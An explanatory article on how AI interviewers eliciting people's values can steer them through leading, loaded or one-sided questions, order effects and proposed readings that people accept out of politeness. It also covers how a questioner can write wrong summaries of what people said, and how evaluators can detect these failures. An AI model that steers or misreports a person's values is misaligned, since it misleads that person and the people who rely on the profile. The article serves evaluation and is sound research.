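# Detecting leading and preference-shaping questions when a language model elicits a person's values

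## What leading questions are and what they can do to an elicited value

Value elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they care about and how they rank it. Pollsters, counsellors and market researchers have long done some of this. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, now do it too, mostly through multi-turn conversations called elicitation dialogues. The model that asks the questions is the questioner. Its questions draw out a person's answers, but they can also change those answers or change what the person values. The resulting profile may look the same whichever of these happens.

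In an invented example, Mara is setting up an assistant on her phone, and it needs to know how she weighs privacy against convenience. It asks, "When an app would save you time in return for your location, how do you decide?" Mara says it depends: she shares her location with the map and the bus timetable, but mostly not with shops. If the assistant had instead asked, "Most people who think about it care more about their privacy than about saving a few minutes. Is that true of you as well?", she would have said she supposed so. If it had asked, "How much convenience would you give up to stop companies exploiting your data?", she would have said quite a lot.

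The opening question is about as neutral as a question on this subject gets. The one about "most people" is a leading question because its form suggests which answer is expected. The one about exploitation is a loaded question because it takes disputed claims or judgements for granted. It assumes both that companies exploit Mara's data and that she would pay something to stop them. Many questions are both leading and loaded, but a question can be loaded without being leading. "Did last year's reckless privacy law change what you share?" leaves Mara free to say yes or no, but she can't easily dispute "reckless".

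A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from describing the same options in different words. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the standard example from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in which people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. For Mara, "keep your location private" and "go without live bus times" may describe the same setting. The terms "leading" and "loaded" describe a question, whereas a framing effect is a change in answers that a single transcript can't show.

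### Where language models already do the asking

The largest case so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries talked to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which reported the results in March 2026, the model asked a set list of questions, including what AI would do for you if you could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-ups to each answer.

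Many people began by talking about productivity. In one of those follow-ups, the interviewer asked what realising this vision would enable for them, and other priorities came up. A wish to automate e-mails became, in Anthropic's words, "in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family".

The follow-up may have uncovered what these people had wanted all along. But it also assumes that a wish about work has some further wish behind it, so people may have supplied one out of politeness, and family is a respectable answer. Some may never have connected e-mail with family until the question linked them, and so left the interview wanting something they hadn't wanted before. The account doesn't show which explanation is right. Claude then sorted each person's hopes into a single primary category, so someone who wanted both better work and more time at home was counted under only one. The headline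 shares, 18.8% for "professional excellence" and 11.1% for "time freedom", depend partly on both the follow-up and the sorting.

Anthropic Interviewer remains in use on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's privacy page for sessions after March 23, 2026. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers are building AI interviewers for market research, public polling, preference elicitation and social science. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes an interviewer that asks people about their background, their work and someone who has had a big impact on them. It is instructed to explore how that relationship shaped the person's identity, values or perspective, which presumes that the relationship did shape them.

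Little of this is value elicitation in the strict sense. Most AI-led interviews ask about experience, and that difference matters when applying their results to questions about values. A person describing how they use a tool at work can draw on memories, but they may have none to consult when asked to rank privacy against convenience, which would seem to make them easier to lead.

### Three failures behind one profile

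Suppose Mara's assistant stores her position on a seven-point scale, where 1 means always putting convenience before privacy and 7 means always putting privacy first. Her position was 4 when the dialogue began, but her profile now shows 6. At least three things could explain the difference.

| | Preference before | Answer in the dialogue | Preference afterwards | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
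| Answer distortion | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Preference change | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong summary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

In answer distortion, the recorded answer differs from what the person prefers, but the preference itself does not change. Mara said "I suppose so" because agreeing was easier than explaining about the bus timetable. In preference change, the person's own stated preference differs after the dialogue by more than measurement noise. Mara no longer likes sharing her location and would say so to anyone who asked. In a wrong summary, the questioner misreports the answer, though the dialogue has changed neither the preference nor the answer. Mara said that it depends, and the questioner wrote down that she puts privacy first.

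Each of the three failures needs its own test. An evaluator can detect a wrong summary by comparing the profile with the transcript, without questioning Mara again. That comparison can't detect the other two failures, because in both the profile accurately repeats what she said. The evaluator can detect a preference change by asking for her preference before and after the dialogue. Answer distortion is harder to detect because those two answers agree, so the evaluator has to notice that her answer during the dialogue doesn't match them. This works only if the before and after answers are free of the pressure that distorted the one in between. If the same assistant asks the final question in the same tone, Mara may go on being agreeable, and the evaluator will mistake a distortion for a preference change.

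Wrong summaries are possible because the system that asks the questions often also writes the summary. Anthropic describes its interviewer as drafting the interview guide, conducting the conversation and synthesising the responses, while researchers refine the guide and validate the findings. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) uses an interviewer that asks one open question about each of ten psychological domains, adds three to five follow-ups that quote the participant's own words, and then writes a summary of the person for each domain. According to its subtitle, such interviews elicit traits and not decision policies. If that is right, a summary can be accurate and still mislead whoever uses it. For example, a summary might record the trait "values privacy" when the assistant needs a policy such as "shares with the map, refuses the shops".

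A mismatch between a value profile and other evidence doesn't identify what went wrong. *AI and My Values* (2026) showed people value profiles, some of which an AI had drawn from their conversations. Where the AI's assessment differed from the person's self-report, the paper asked whether the difference revealed a blind spot in self-knowledge or a limitation of the AI. Either is possible. Anthropic (2025) found a similar gap when it tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals in 10- to 15-minute conversations. Of these people, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmenting what they do and 35% as automating it, while the company's separate analysis of Claude conversations showed 47% augmentation and 49% automation. Anthropic offers five possible explanations, including differences between the samples and self-reports that diverge from practice. The wording of the interviewer's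 questions, which Anthropic doesn't list, could be a sixth.

### A leading question may move nobody

Suppose Mara's colleague Tomas, who spent ten years in data protection and has heard many versions of this conversation, is asked the earlier question about "most people who think about it". He says that isn't true of him, because he has thought about it a good deal and shares nearly everything. The question was as leading for Tomas as it was for Mara, since its wording was the same, but it had no effect on his answer.

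The reverse case, in which each question is even-handed but the set is one-sided, is harder to spot. Suppose the assistant asks Mara six questions: whether she has ever had an account broken into, who can see her location now, and what an insurer, an employer, a former partner and the police would each learn from it. It doesn't ask about the hours that live bus times save her. Then it asks her to rank privacy and convenience. A reviewer who checks the transcript line by line will find nothing to flag, even though Mara has spent ten minutes thinking only about privacy before ranking the two.

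Interview systems do choose their topics. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an AI interviewer that looks ahead before it asks. Every two turns a planning component simulates three possible continuations of the conversation, with a language model inventing the interviewee's replies, and recommends the direction with the highest expected score. The score for an interview is

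$$U = \alpha C - \beta L + \gamma E,$$

where C is coverage of the planned subtopics, L is the cost of the questions to the interviewee, E is coverage of relevant subtopics that the interviewee brings up, and the three weights are for the researcher to set. Anugraha and colleagues are explicit that the system optimises over which subtopics to pursue, and in what order, as well as over phrasing, because both influence the responses. Nothing in U counts against moving the interviewee. They do mention that researchers could add terms for clarity, rapport or ethical constraints. For a study of how people use AI at work, which is what they built it for, the omission is probably harmless. Point the same planner at someone's values and it becomes a real gap.

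The example interview in that paper also appears to contain a leading question. In one simulated continuation, the invented interviewee talks of using AI to "stress-test" assumptions. The interviewer's next real question invites the interviewee to think of AI as "a kind of 'stress test'" for their own reasoning, and the interviewee begins the answer by saying that they treat AI as a deliberate stress test for their own reasoning. The system seems to have put its guess about the answer into the question, then collected the repeated phrase as data. The printed passage starts mid-interview, though, so the phrase may have come up earlier. The interviewee was also a language model, and people may be less likely to go along with a suggestion. Still, the question was open-ended and asked "how", so a check for yes-or-no suggestions would have missed it.

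Expectations can enter even earlier, when the interview is planned. In the test with professionals, Anthropic included its hypotheses about each group of participants in the instructions the model used to draft its interview plan. Human researchers reviewed the plan before use, and it is normal for researchers to have hypotheses. But a questioner whose instructions include the expected answer can favour that answer through its wording or its choice of follow-ups, and only bias in the wording is obvious.

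The order of questions can also affect answers, even when no single question is leading. The 81,000-person study asked about hopes first and concerns afterwards, and Anthropic says this may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between the two. It argues that the format can't explain everything, because if the interview's structure were producing the overlap between hopes and matching fears, the overlap should be roughly uniform across topics, but it ranges from 1.6 to 3.0 times. This is a fair point but not a decisive one, since question order could easily affect some topics more than others. Reversing the order for a random half of the respondents would settle the matter.

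Definitions that mix wording with effect are therefore hard to apply in practice. The measure in *InterviewPlayground* counts interviewer utterances that "suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption, or steer the participant". The first two criteria concern wording, but steering concerns the effect on the participant. The LLM judge, a language model that rates transcripts against written criteria, sees only a ten-turn excerpt. It can identify an attempt to steer, but it can't tell whether the participant's view changed, because the transcript doesn't show what that view was beforehand. Agreement among raters doesn't fix this. A count of leading questions is so a measure of the risk of influence. A low count shows that the questioner avoided one known way of influencing people, and a high count is a good reason to measure the effect.

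### What counts as a fault

The use of the word "failure" so far assumes that Mara had a preference of 4 and that the dialogue should not have changed it. Many people who study values would dispute both assumptions.

*Knowing What You Want* (2011) describes an "article of faith" among students of value and choice that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning can bring these out without changing them. This view is very useful in practice because it supplies a right answer. An evaluator can compare the profile with the value that was there before and call any difference an error. The view also fits some cases well. Tomas did have a settled view, and a questioner that reported him as a privacy enthusiast would be wrong.

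However, a large body of decision research suggests that people often work out what they prefer at the moment someone asks. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations, so they construct specific preferences from more basic values, looking for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. A question is one such cue. Kanwal and Tran review further evidence that expressed preferences vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and that survey researchers have documented effects of wording and order. Kanwal and Tran conclude that elicitation is itself an intervention in how preferences form. If so, nobody can follow the instruction to "leave it as you found it" in every case, because some questions ask about preferences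 that were not definite beforehand.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* notes that researchers often see core values as relatively stable, while the trade-offs among those values are often ill-defined. Mara may have cared about both privacy and catching her bus for twenty years without ever deciding how much of one she would give up for the other. Value elicitation usually tries to measure that trade-off. Kanwal and Tran add a related finding from research on choices, that making a choice alters later preferences most often when the initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An evaluator should therefore expect leading questions to have the largest effects on trade-offs that people have not thought about, and should not be reassured by a test that covers only lifelong values.

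Neutral wording may not prevent a question from distorting the answer. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001), which is about environmental values, argues that emotionally neutral, direct question-and-answer formats poorly match how people think and speak about some values, especially ethical ones. A neutral question can therefore miss part of what a person values, even if it avoids adding to it as a leading question can. This weakens the case for treating the answer to a neutral question as the person's true value and any different answer as a deviation. The neutral version is still useful for comparison, which needs only a fixed reference.

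A further position accepts that people will change and asks whether they stand by the change. Kanwal and Tran build this into a formal sketch of how an AI system and a person affect each other. At each step t there is a state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and their beliefs b. The system takes an action a inside an interaction structure m, meaning the way it presents information, frames options or asks for input, and all three states may move. Where they move is a matter of chance, with probabilities that depend on everything just listed. With a prime for the value at the next step, that is

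$$P(x', \theta', b' \mid x, \theta, b, a, m).$$

One of the proposed constraints is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person's dissatisfaction with the whole interaction, judged by their preferences at the end (θ at time T), stay below some tolerance. If Mara works out during a dialogue that she does care about her location data, and a week later is glad she did, the dialogue does not count as a failure by this standard.

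The difficulty with this test is that the dialogue has already shaped the person who judges it. If a questioner changed Mara thoroughly enough, she would endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this test alone. They also ask that a person's preferences stay coherent and well grounded in evidence, and that the system keep within bounds against manipulation. A stricter rule would permit only what no version of the person could object to. They discuss a criterion of this sort from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every preference the person might come to have. They object that it would often recommend doing nothing, which for a questioner means asking no questions.

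The formula's separation of beliefs from preferences helps with a common case, in which a question changes someone's preference by giving them information. If the assistant asks "Did you know that this shop sells location data?" and the shop does, Mara may turn against sharing for a good reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes such shifts, in which what people find useful changes because their beliefs about the facts change, from changes in the values themselves through drift, deliberate choice or transformation. A shift caused by learning a true fact is the easiest kind to defend. If the shop does not sell location data, the same question gives Mara a false belief, and the resulting preference is hard to defend however firmly she holds it.

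Some interviewers would deny that challenging a respondent is a fault. Ivey and colleagues cite a typology that distinguishes doxastic interviews, which collect what people think, from epistemic ones, in which the interviewer tests and disputes what people say. Epistemic interviewers may use leading questions on purpose, which is why Ivey and colleagues' measure describes an interview without grading it. American courts also make the rule depend on the purpose of the questioning. Lawyers may generally lead a witness on cross-examination, but not when they examine their own. So the same question can be good practice in a dialogue meant to help someone think and bad practice in one meant to record what they already thought. Even a change that Mara welcomes will make a study inaccurate if it claims to report what people wanted before the interview.

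### Saying in advance what will count as steering

Data can't settle that dispute. If people move two points towards privacy, an evaluator can call the shift contamination or say that they were making up their minds, and both readings will fit the data. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as steering before seeing the data. Steering is answer distortion or preference change in a direction traceable to the questioner, whether or not anyone intended it. A usable criterion has to address direction, the link to the questioner, persistence and endorsement, which don't all serve the same purpose.

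Steering differs from noise in having a direction. According to *Measuring Labile Values*, someone who elicits values can induce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements. Random error makes a profile unreliable without steering anyone. Systematic error is the simplest case of steering, as when people drift towards privacy because the questions favour it. Extreme judgements are harder to detect, because a questioner that agrees with everybody may move some people from 5 to 7 and others from 3 to 1 and leave the average unchanged. To catch this, an evaluator has to define direction in advance, relative to each person's starting point as well as to the scale.

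A change has to be linked to the questioner because people also change when they reflect, when time passes, or when anyone raises the subject. A comparison has to show that this questioner made a difference, and it should also show which part of the set-up was responsible. Kanwal and Tran therefore separate the system's action a from the interaction structure m, which designers and institutions determine. If a human-approved interview guide puts all the questions about data breaches first, replacing the model won't help.

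A shift in Mara's answer probably reflects a changed preference if it is still there a week later, and only a distorted answer if it disappears as soon as she answers in private. Steering should not be defined to require persistence, because that would exclude every answer distortion. Even a passing "I suppose so" has lasting effects if the assistant stores it and acts on it for a year. Any statement that a shift is lasting should specify the delay, since "lasting" could mean an hour or a month.

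Whether a change in a person's value is a fault depends on whether they endorse it, and measuring endorsement takes more than a satisfaction form. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) says its own post-interview questionnaire supports claims about perceived clarity and comfort but not about the accuracy of the evidence. Silence during the dialogue doesn't show endorsement either. In the human interviews behind *InterviewPlayground*, on subjects such as weight and ethnic identity, uncomfortable participants often said nothing to the interviewer and complained only in the survey afterwards. A better test would show Mara the questions she got, tell her which way they leaned, and have someone other than the questioner ask whether she stands by her new answer.

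In the advance statement for Mara's assistant, the evaluator might commit to reporting steering if people who talk to the assistant move at least half a point further towards the side its questions favour than people who answer a neutral version on the same topics. Shifts that appear only in the dialogue would count as answer distortion, and shifts still present after a week would count as preference change. Changes that people endorse after seeing the questions would be reported separately, and would count as faults only if the profile is presented as a description of what the person valued beforehand. The half point and the week are arbitrary, and other figures could be defended.

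The same rule applies to the follow-up about underlying hopes in Anthropic's study. The question could plausibly move answers from work towards life outside work. Showing that it caused such a shift would require a group of respondents who never got the question, and showing that the shift lasted would require contacting respondents again later. One may guess that many of the people who arrived at "more time with my family" would happily endorse that answer, but a report on what they wanted at the start would still have to show the answers they gave before the follow-up.

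## How wording, order and framing change survey answers

Pollsters have long known how to test whether a question's wording affects the answers. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly give different forms of a question to different people in the same survey, as Franklin and Marshall College Poll's *Ballot Initiatives* explains. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including their opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible.

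The best-known case dates from 1940, when the pollster Elmo Roper asked half of an American sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Donald Rugg published the results in 1941. According to Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would "not allow" such speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them. The effect is the difference between the two groups once both questions point the same way:

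$$75\% \text{ (no to "allow")} - 54\% \text{ (yes to "forbid")} = 21 \text{ points}.$$

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1974 and twice in 1976. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) reports that in their surveys nearly 80% opposed forbidding the speeches and about 55% favoured allowing them. So roughly 20% would forbid the speeches and 45% would not allow them. Both figures had dropped by thirty points or more in a generation, but the gap between them was still about 25 points.

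The effect is less regular on other topics. In New Zealand in 1989, Frankovic reports, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% of those who got the reversed statement disagreed that it should forbid them. In the same year's General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, and 32% said it should not allow them. But when that survey asked about a speech by an "admitted communist", the wording made almost no difference: 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic regards double-digit wording effects as the exception. Across the forbid/allow research since 1940, the gap is quite large on average but varies hugely from one experiment to the next. An evaluator therefore can't look up the size of a wording effect and subtract it from a result. Schuman and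 Presser's *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* archives data from more than 200 such experiments in 34 surveys, but even that doesn't include the effect size for a new question about location data.

### Four stages of an answer

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a question into four stages: understanding it (comprehension), recalling relevant information (retrieval), forming a view from that information (judgement), and fitting the view to the available answers (response). When the assistant asks Mara how she weighs privacy against convenience, she works out what it means by "privacy", remembers the shops and the bus timetable, decides how much each matters, and picks a number or a sentence. In the last stage, she also decides whether to say what she thinks.

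The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offer an account of the two middle stages. On their view people mostly don't carry finished answers around. They hold a mixture of considerations, some of which conflict, and an answer reflects an average of whichever ones are in mind at that moment. As a simplified sketch, score each consideration c as +1 if it favours privacy and −1 if it favours convenience. If k of them come to mind, the answer is

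$$a = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i.$$

Suppose Mara has three considerations on each side. A neutral question brings two from each side to mind, so her answer is (2 − 2)/4, or 0. After six questions about break-ins, insurers and former partners, she thinks of all three privacy considerations and only one about the bus, so her answer is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, even though she still holds the same six considerations. Tomas would give much the same answer whichever considerations came to mind, because nearly all of his favour sharing. This account predicts large wording effects when people are ambivalent and small ones when they are settled, which fits the evidence on weak preferences that Kanwal and Tran reviewed.

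Some wording effects fade over time. CBS News and *The New York Times* asked people whether the Iraq war had been worth the costs. For a random half of each sample, the question described the outcome as "the result of the war", and for the other half as "removing Saddam Hussein from power". Frankovic reports that early on, more people called the war worthwhile when the question mentioned Saddam, but that later polls showed little or no difference. Perhaps by then people had formed opinions about the war that didn't depend on which outcome the interviewer mentioned.

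### Which stage each effect works on

Some wording effects arise from how respondents understand a term. The General Social Survey has asked random parts of its sample whether the country spends too little on "welfare" or too little on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, roughly a fifth to a quarter said too little for "welfare", compared with more than three-fifths for "assistance to the poor". The phrases could describe much the same spending, but respondents don't seem to understand them that way. "Welfare" probably also affects retrieval by bringing less sympathetic recipients to mind. Sometimes people misread a term. Effortmark mentions a 2011 British survey whose respondents were enthusiastic about "free schools", a label that refers to how a school is governed, not to fees. It is hard to predict which words will matter. Schuman and Presser expected "abortion" and "ending a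 pregnancy" to produce different answers, as "forbid" and "allow" do, but respondents treated the two as equivalent.

Question order mainly affects retrieval and judgement. In a 1948 survey experiment that Schuman and Presser later replicated, one question asked whether the United States should let reporters from Communist countries come in and send back the news as they saw it. Another asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters do the same. Effortmark reports far fewer yes answers to the question about Communist reporters when it came first. The usual published figures for 1948 are a little over a third answering yes when it came first and almost three-quarters when it came second. The question about American reporters probably brought a comparison to mind, and people who had just claimed a right for their own reporters then judged it unfair to deny the same right to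 others. It is debatable whether fairness distorts the answer here or leads to a better-considered view.

Schuman and Presser tried to characterize order effects and largely failed, concluding that the effects can be very large and are hard to predict. They found that general summary questions are especially susceptible, and recommended building up the answer from specific questions where possible. This is a problem for value elicitation because "which matters more to you, privacy or convenience?" is about as general as a summary question gets, and it tends to come last in an elicitation dialogue, after everything before it has influenced the person's answer.

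The clearest example of framing at the judgement stage is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group had the same two programmes described by deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take more risks to avoid losses than to increase gains. Some of the effect may come from comprehension, because a reader can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. In 2014 the Many Labs project,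 which repeated thirteen psychology experiments in 36 samples, found a smaller disease effect than the original study had. It also replicated the effects of "forbid" and of the reporter questions.

Researchers have disagreed about whether "forbid" affects how people arrive at an attitude or how they turn it into an answer. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". That would be an effect on what people understand or call to mind. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the gap arises while people locate their attitude or while they map it onto an answer. Holleman (2006), in *The Meanings of ‘Yes’ and ‘No’*, concludes that it arises in the mapping, because respondents with similar attitudes translate them differently into a yes or a no. The leading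 hypothesis had been that moderate people find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" extreme, so they say no to whichever question they get. Ten experiments supported only part of this hypothesis. The gap also arose because answers to "allow" questions have less definite meanings. If Holleman is right, Rugg's 21-point gap could appear between two groups with the same attitudes.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, also occurs at the response stage. Some people agree out of politeness or deference, and others to save effort. In the extreme case, the respondent understands the question but answers it without any retrieval or judgement. The psychologist Douglas Jackson gave the same people a scale of authoritarian statements and a second scale in which every statement meant the opposite. Scores on the two scales should have correlated negatively, but they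 had a high positive correlation. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, close to 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and close to 60% of another agreed with the reverse. They still called their chapter on the subject "The Acquiescence Quagmire", because the effects were much less clear-cut than they had expected. Two statements that look like opposites often aren't, so a person can accept or reject both without contradiction.

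Leaving out an answer option also changes the results. When Schuman and Presser asked whether local courts deal too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, 6.8% volunteered that they didn't know. When the question offered not having enough information as an answer, 29.0% chose it. They also estimated, from questions about an obscure trade bill, that around 30% of the public will give an opinion on a law they know nothing about if the question has no explicit "don't know" option. Effortmark adds that some people who do have a view will choose an easy non-answer if the question offers one. For Mara, the important option is probably "it depends".

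### When a chatbot proposes the answer

A questioner will often check its summary of a person's values by saying something like "So privacy comes first for you. Is that right?" This is sensible, but it also gives the person a statement to agree with.

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this kind in a web survey of American adults in July 2024. A chatbot completed interviews with 1,803 people, about 601 in each of three randomly assigned conditions. The topics were the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, a preferred news source and the respondent's occupation. In one condition, the chatbot assigned an open-ended answer to a category and asked the respondent whether that was correct. Three human coders then categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question, which allows a comparison with the chatbot's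 categories.

| Question | Respondents who confirmed the chatbot's category | Cases where human coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue | 96% | 80% |
| Economy: good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Economy: reason | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

Respondents accepted the chatbot's category more than 90% of the time on every question, regardless of how often the coders disagreed. Barari and colleagues interpret this as acquiescence. The comparison doesn't prove it, because respondents know what they meant and coders can only judge what they typed. Someone who typed a vague answer about prices may have been thinking of the category that the chatbot chose. But coders decided that no category fitted in 10 to 40% of cases, while respondents said so in less than 5%, and respondents' knowledge of their own meaning doesn't easily explain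 that gap. A more direct test would have the chatbot deliberately offer a wrong category to a random half of respondents and count how many accept it.

The overall distribution of answers was similar across conditions. Category shares in the confirmation condition correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 with those in the other conditions, and people who rejected a category often chose a similar one. This is reassuring for a pollster who wants national totals, but less so for someone building a value profile, which has to be right about one person. If Mara's assistant misreads her and she politely confirms the misreading, the wrong summary becomes an answer distortion, and a reviewer who compares the profile with the transcript will find that they match.

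Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no check with a list of categories in which the chatbot's choice appears as the default or suggested one. A list would help, but marking one item as suggested keeps much of the pressure to agree. In another of their conditions, the chatbot mostly asked people to say more about an answer. The fuller answers were more specific and gave more reasons, but showed little sign of new subjects. Asking openly for detail therefore looks safer than proposing an interpretation, at least on these topics. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family that was already old at the time, so its coding errors are weak evidence about current systems, but people's readiness to say yes is less likely to have changed.

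### Changing only the question in reward-model training

Companies often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and fit a reward model, which scores outputs so that the ones people chose tend to score higher. Fitting the model requires an assumption about how people turn what they care about into a choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to influence people to choose the way this assumption describes. In one experiment, they changed only the question.

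The task was a simple driving game. The researchers first taught participants the points: for instance, each move cost one, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, which for an assumed score S gives

$$P(\text{path 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

The experiment compared two versions of S. *Partial return* is the total points collected along the path. *Regret* counts the points thrown away by bad decisions:

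$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right],$$

where V* is the best total still available from position s, and Q* is the best total available after first taking action a there. S is then minus the regret. A car that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination does well on partial return and badly on regret.

Nine people saw the question "Which path do you prefer?", nine saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The "immediate outcomes" wording moved choices towards partial return, a small but statistically significant effect. The "decision-making" wording moved them towards regret, but this effect was not statistically significant.

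A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the car to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make answers follow the *change in expected return*. This is the points collected plus the best expected total from the end of the path, minus the best expected total from its start. Unlike regret, this measure is higher when a path ends luckily. Choices moved slightly towards it, but not significantly. They moved significantly towards regret, which the wording wasn't meant to encourage.

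With ten people per group and several comparisons, that could be a fluke. The statistical test also compared individual choices, and each person made many, so it probably overstates the certainty. Even so, the follow-up is a good reason to check every direction in which answers might move, not only the one the designer had in mind. An evaluator who tests Mara's assistant only for a lean towards privacy could miss that its questions make people sound more decisive or more cautious.

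Everyone in the experiment learned the same points, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could treat participants' goals as fixed and attribute the differences in their answers to how they expressed those goals. People's own values have no points table, so their goals can't be treated as fixed in the same way. The shifted answers also may not be errors, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which reflects better decision-making?" are different questions, and someone could truthfully answer them differently. A questioner that asks Mara which choice is *wiser* and records her answer as what she *wants* is likewise treating two different questions as one.

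### What to look for in a dialogue

A reviewer can find the features below in a transcript. Each is listed with the stage it most plausibly affects. The examples are invented, and the evidence comes mostly from surveys on public issues.

| Feature | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| A label that carries a judgement | "surveillance" for location sharing | Comprehension |
| A disputed claim taken for granted | "Since shops misuse this data, how much would you share?" | Comprehension |
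| Earlier questions all on one side | Five questions about break-ins, then a ranking | Retrieval |
| An earlier answer used as a commitment | "You said companies should be open with you. So shouldn't they ask first?" | Judgement |
| One option described only by its losses | "Would you give up your privacy for bus times?" | Judgement |
| A different criterion from the one recorded | "Which would be wiser?", stored as a preference | Judgement |
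| A strong verb where a milder one would do | "Should the phone forbid this?" | Response |
| A statement to agree with | "You'd put privacy first, wouldn't you?" | Response |
| A proposed reading with yes or no | "So privacy matters most. Is that correct?" | Response |
| No room for "it depends" or "I don't know" | "Privacy or convenience?" | Response |

Schuman and Presser found that spelling out the negative side of a question has little effect on answers when the question already makes that side clear, so adding a counterargument to every question won't always fix leading wording.

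The evaluator can turn any row into a split-ballot experiment by altering the feature it describes for a random half of the people. In a printed questionnaire everything else stays the same, but a language model adapts its next question to the last answer, so a small change in the second turn can produce two quite different conversations by the tenth. The difference in the final profiles then measures the combined effect of the altered wording and everything that followed from it. To isolate the effect of the wording, the evaluator can compare the answers to the altered question itself or script the remaining turns.

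### A changed person or a changed answer

Each person in a split-ballot experiment answers one version of a question, usually once. Suppose people who get a neutral question about privacy average 4 on the seven-point scale, and people who get a leading one average 5. Random assignment makes it about as secure as social research allows to conclude that the leading question raised the recorded answers by a point. But the same averages would appear whether the question persuaded people, helped them notice something they already cared about, or led some to give agreeable answers without changing anyone's preference. The averages also don't show whose answers the wording affected, or which wording came closer to what people want.

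A wording that at first affects only the response stage may later affect the preference itself. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments, with 655 participants in total, on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecues in public places. Participants gave their attitude to either forbidding or allowing the thing in question, read arguments for and against, and gave their attitude again. Attitudes changed more under "forbid" than under "allow". The paper's explanation is that "forbid" makes people less inclined to favour arguments that suit their existing view. Because participants also read arguments, the result doesn't show that a question alone changes anyone's attitude. But many elicitation dialogues mix questions with information, and in those the choice of verb could affect both Mara's immediate answer and how she judges what she hears next.

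To tell whether people's preferences changed or only their answers did, the evaluator has to ask both groups the same neutral question later, away from the questioner, and see whether the one-point difference remains.

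## Rating transcripts for leading questions

Reading Mara's transcript is a natural place to start because it doesn't need her cooperation, as asking her again a week later would. Several people label what the questioner said using written criteria, and the evaluator measures how much they agree. A language model can do the labelling instead if its labels match theirs well enough. The labels show how much the questioner tried to lead, but not whether this influenced anyone.

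### What to label, and by which rules

The evaluator first has to decide whether to rate whole turns or single questions, since a turn can contain several questions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, coded all 428 turns of a voice interviewer that asked 15 university students about their use of AI. The interviewer was told to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns that contained a question contained at least two. If raters label whole turns, one leading question causes the neutral questions in the same turn to be marked as leading, and an interviewer that groups its questions looks worse than one that asks the same questions separately. It is safer to label each question separately. Statements need labels too, because "That's a sensible worry" can be as leading as a question.

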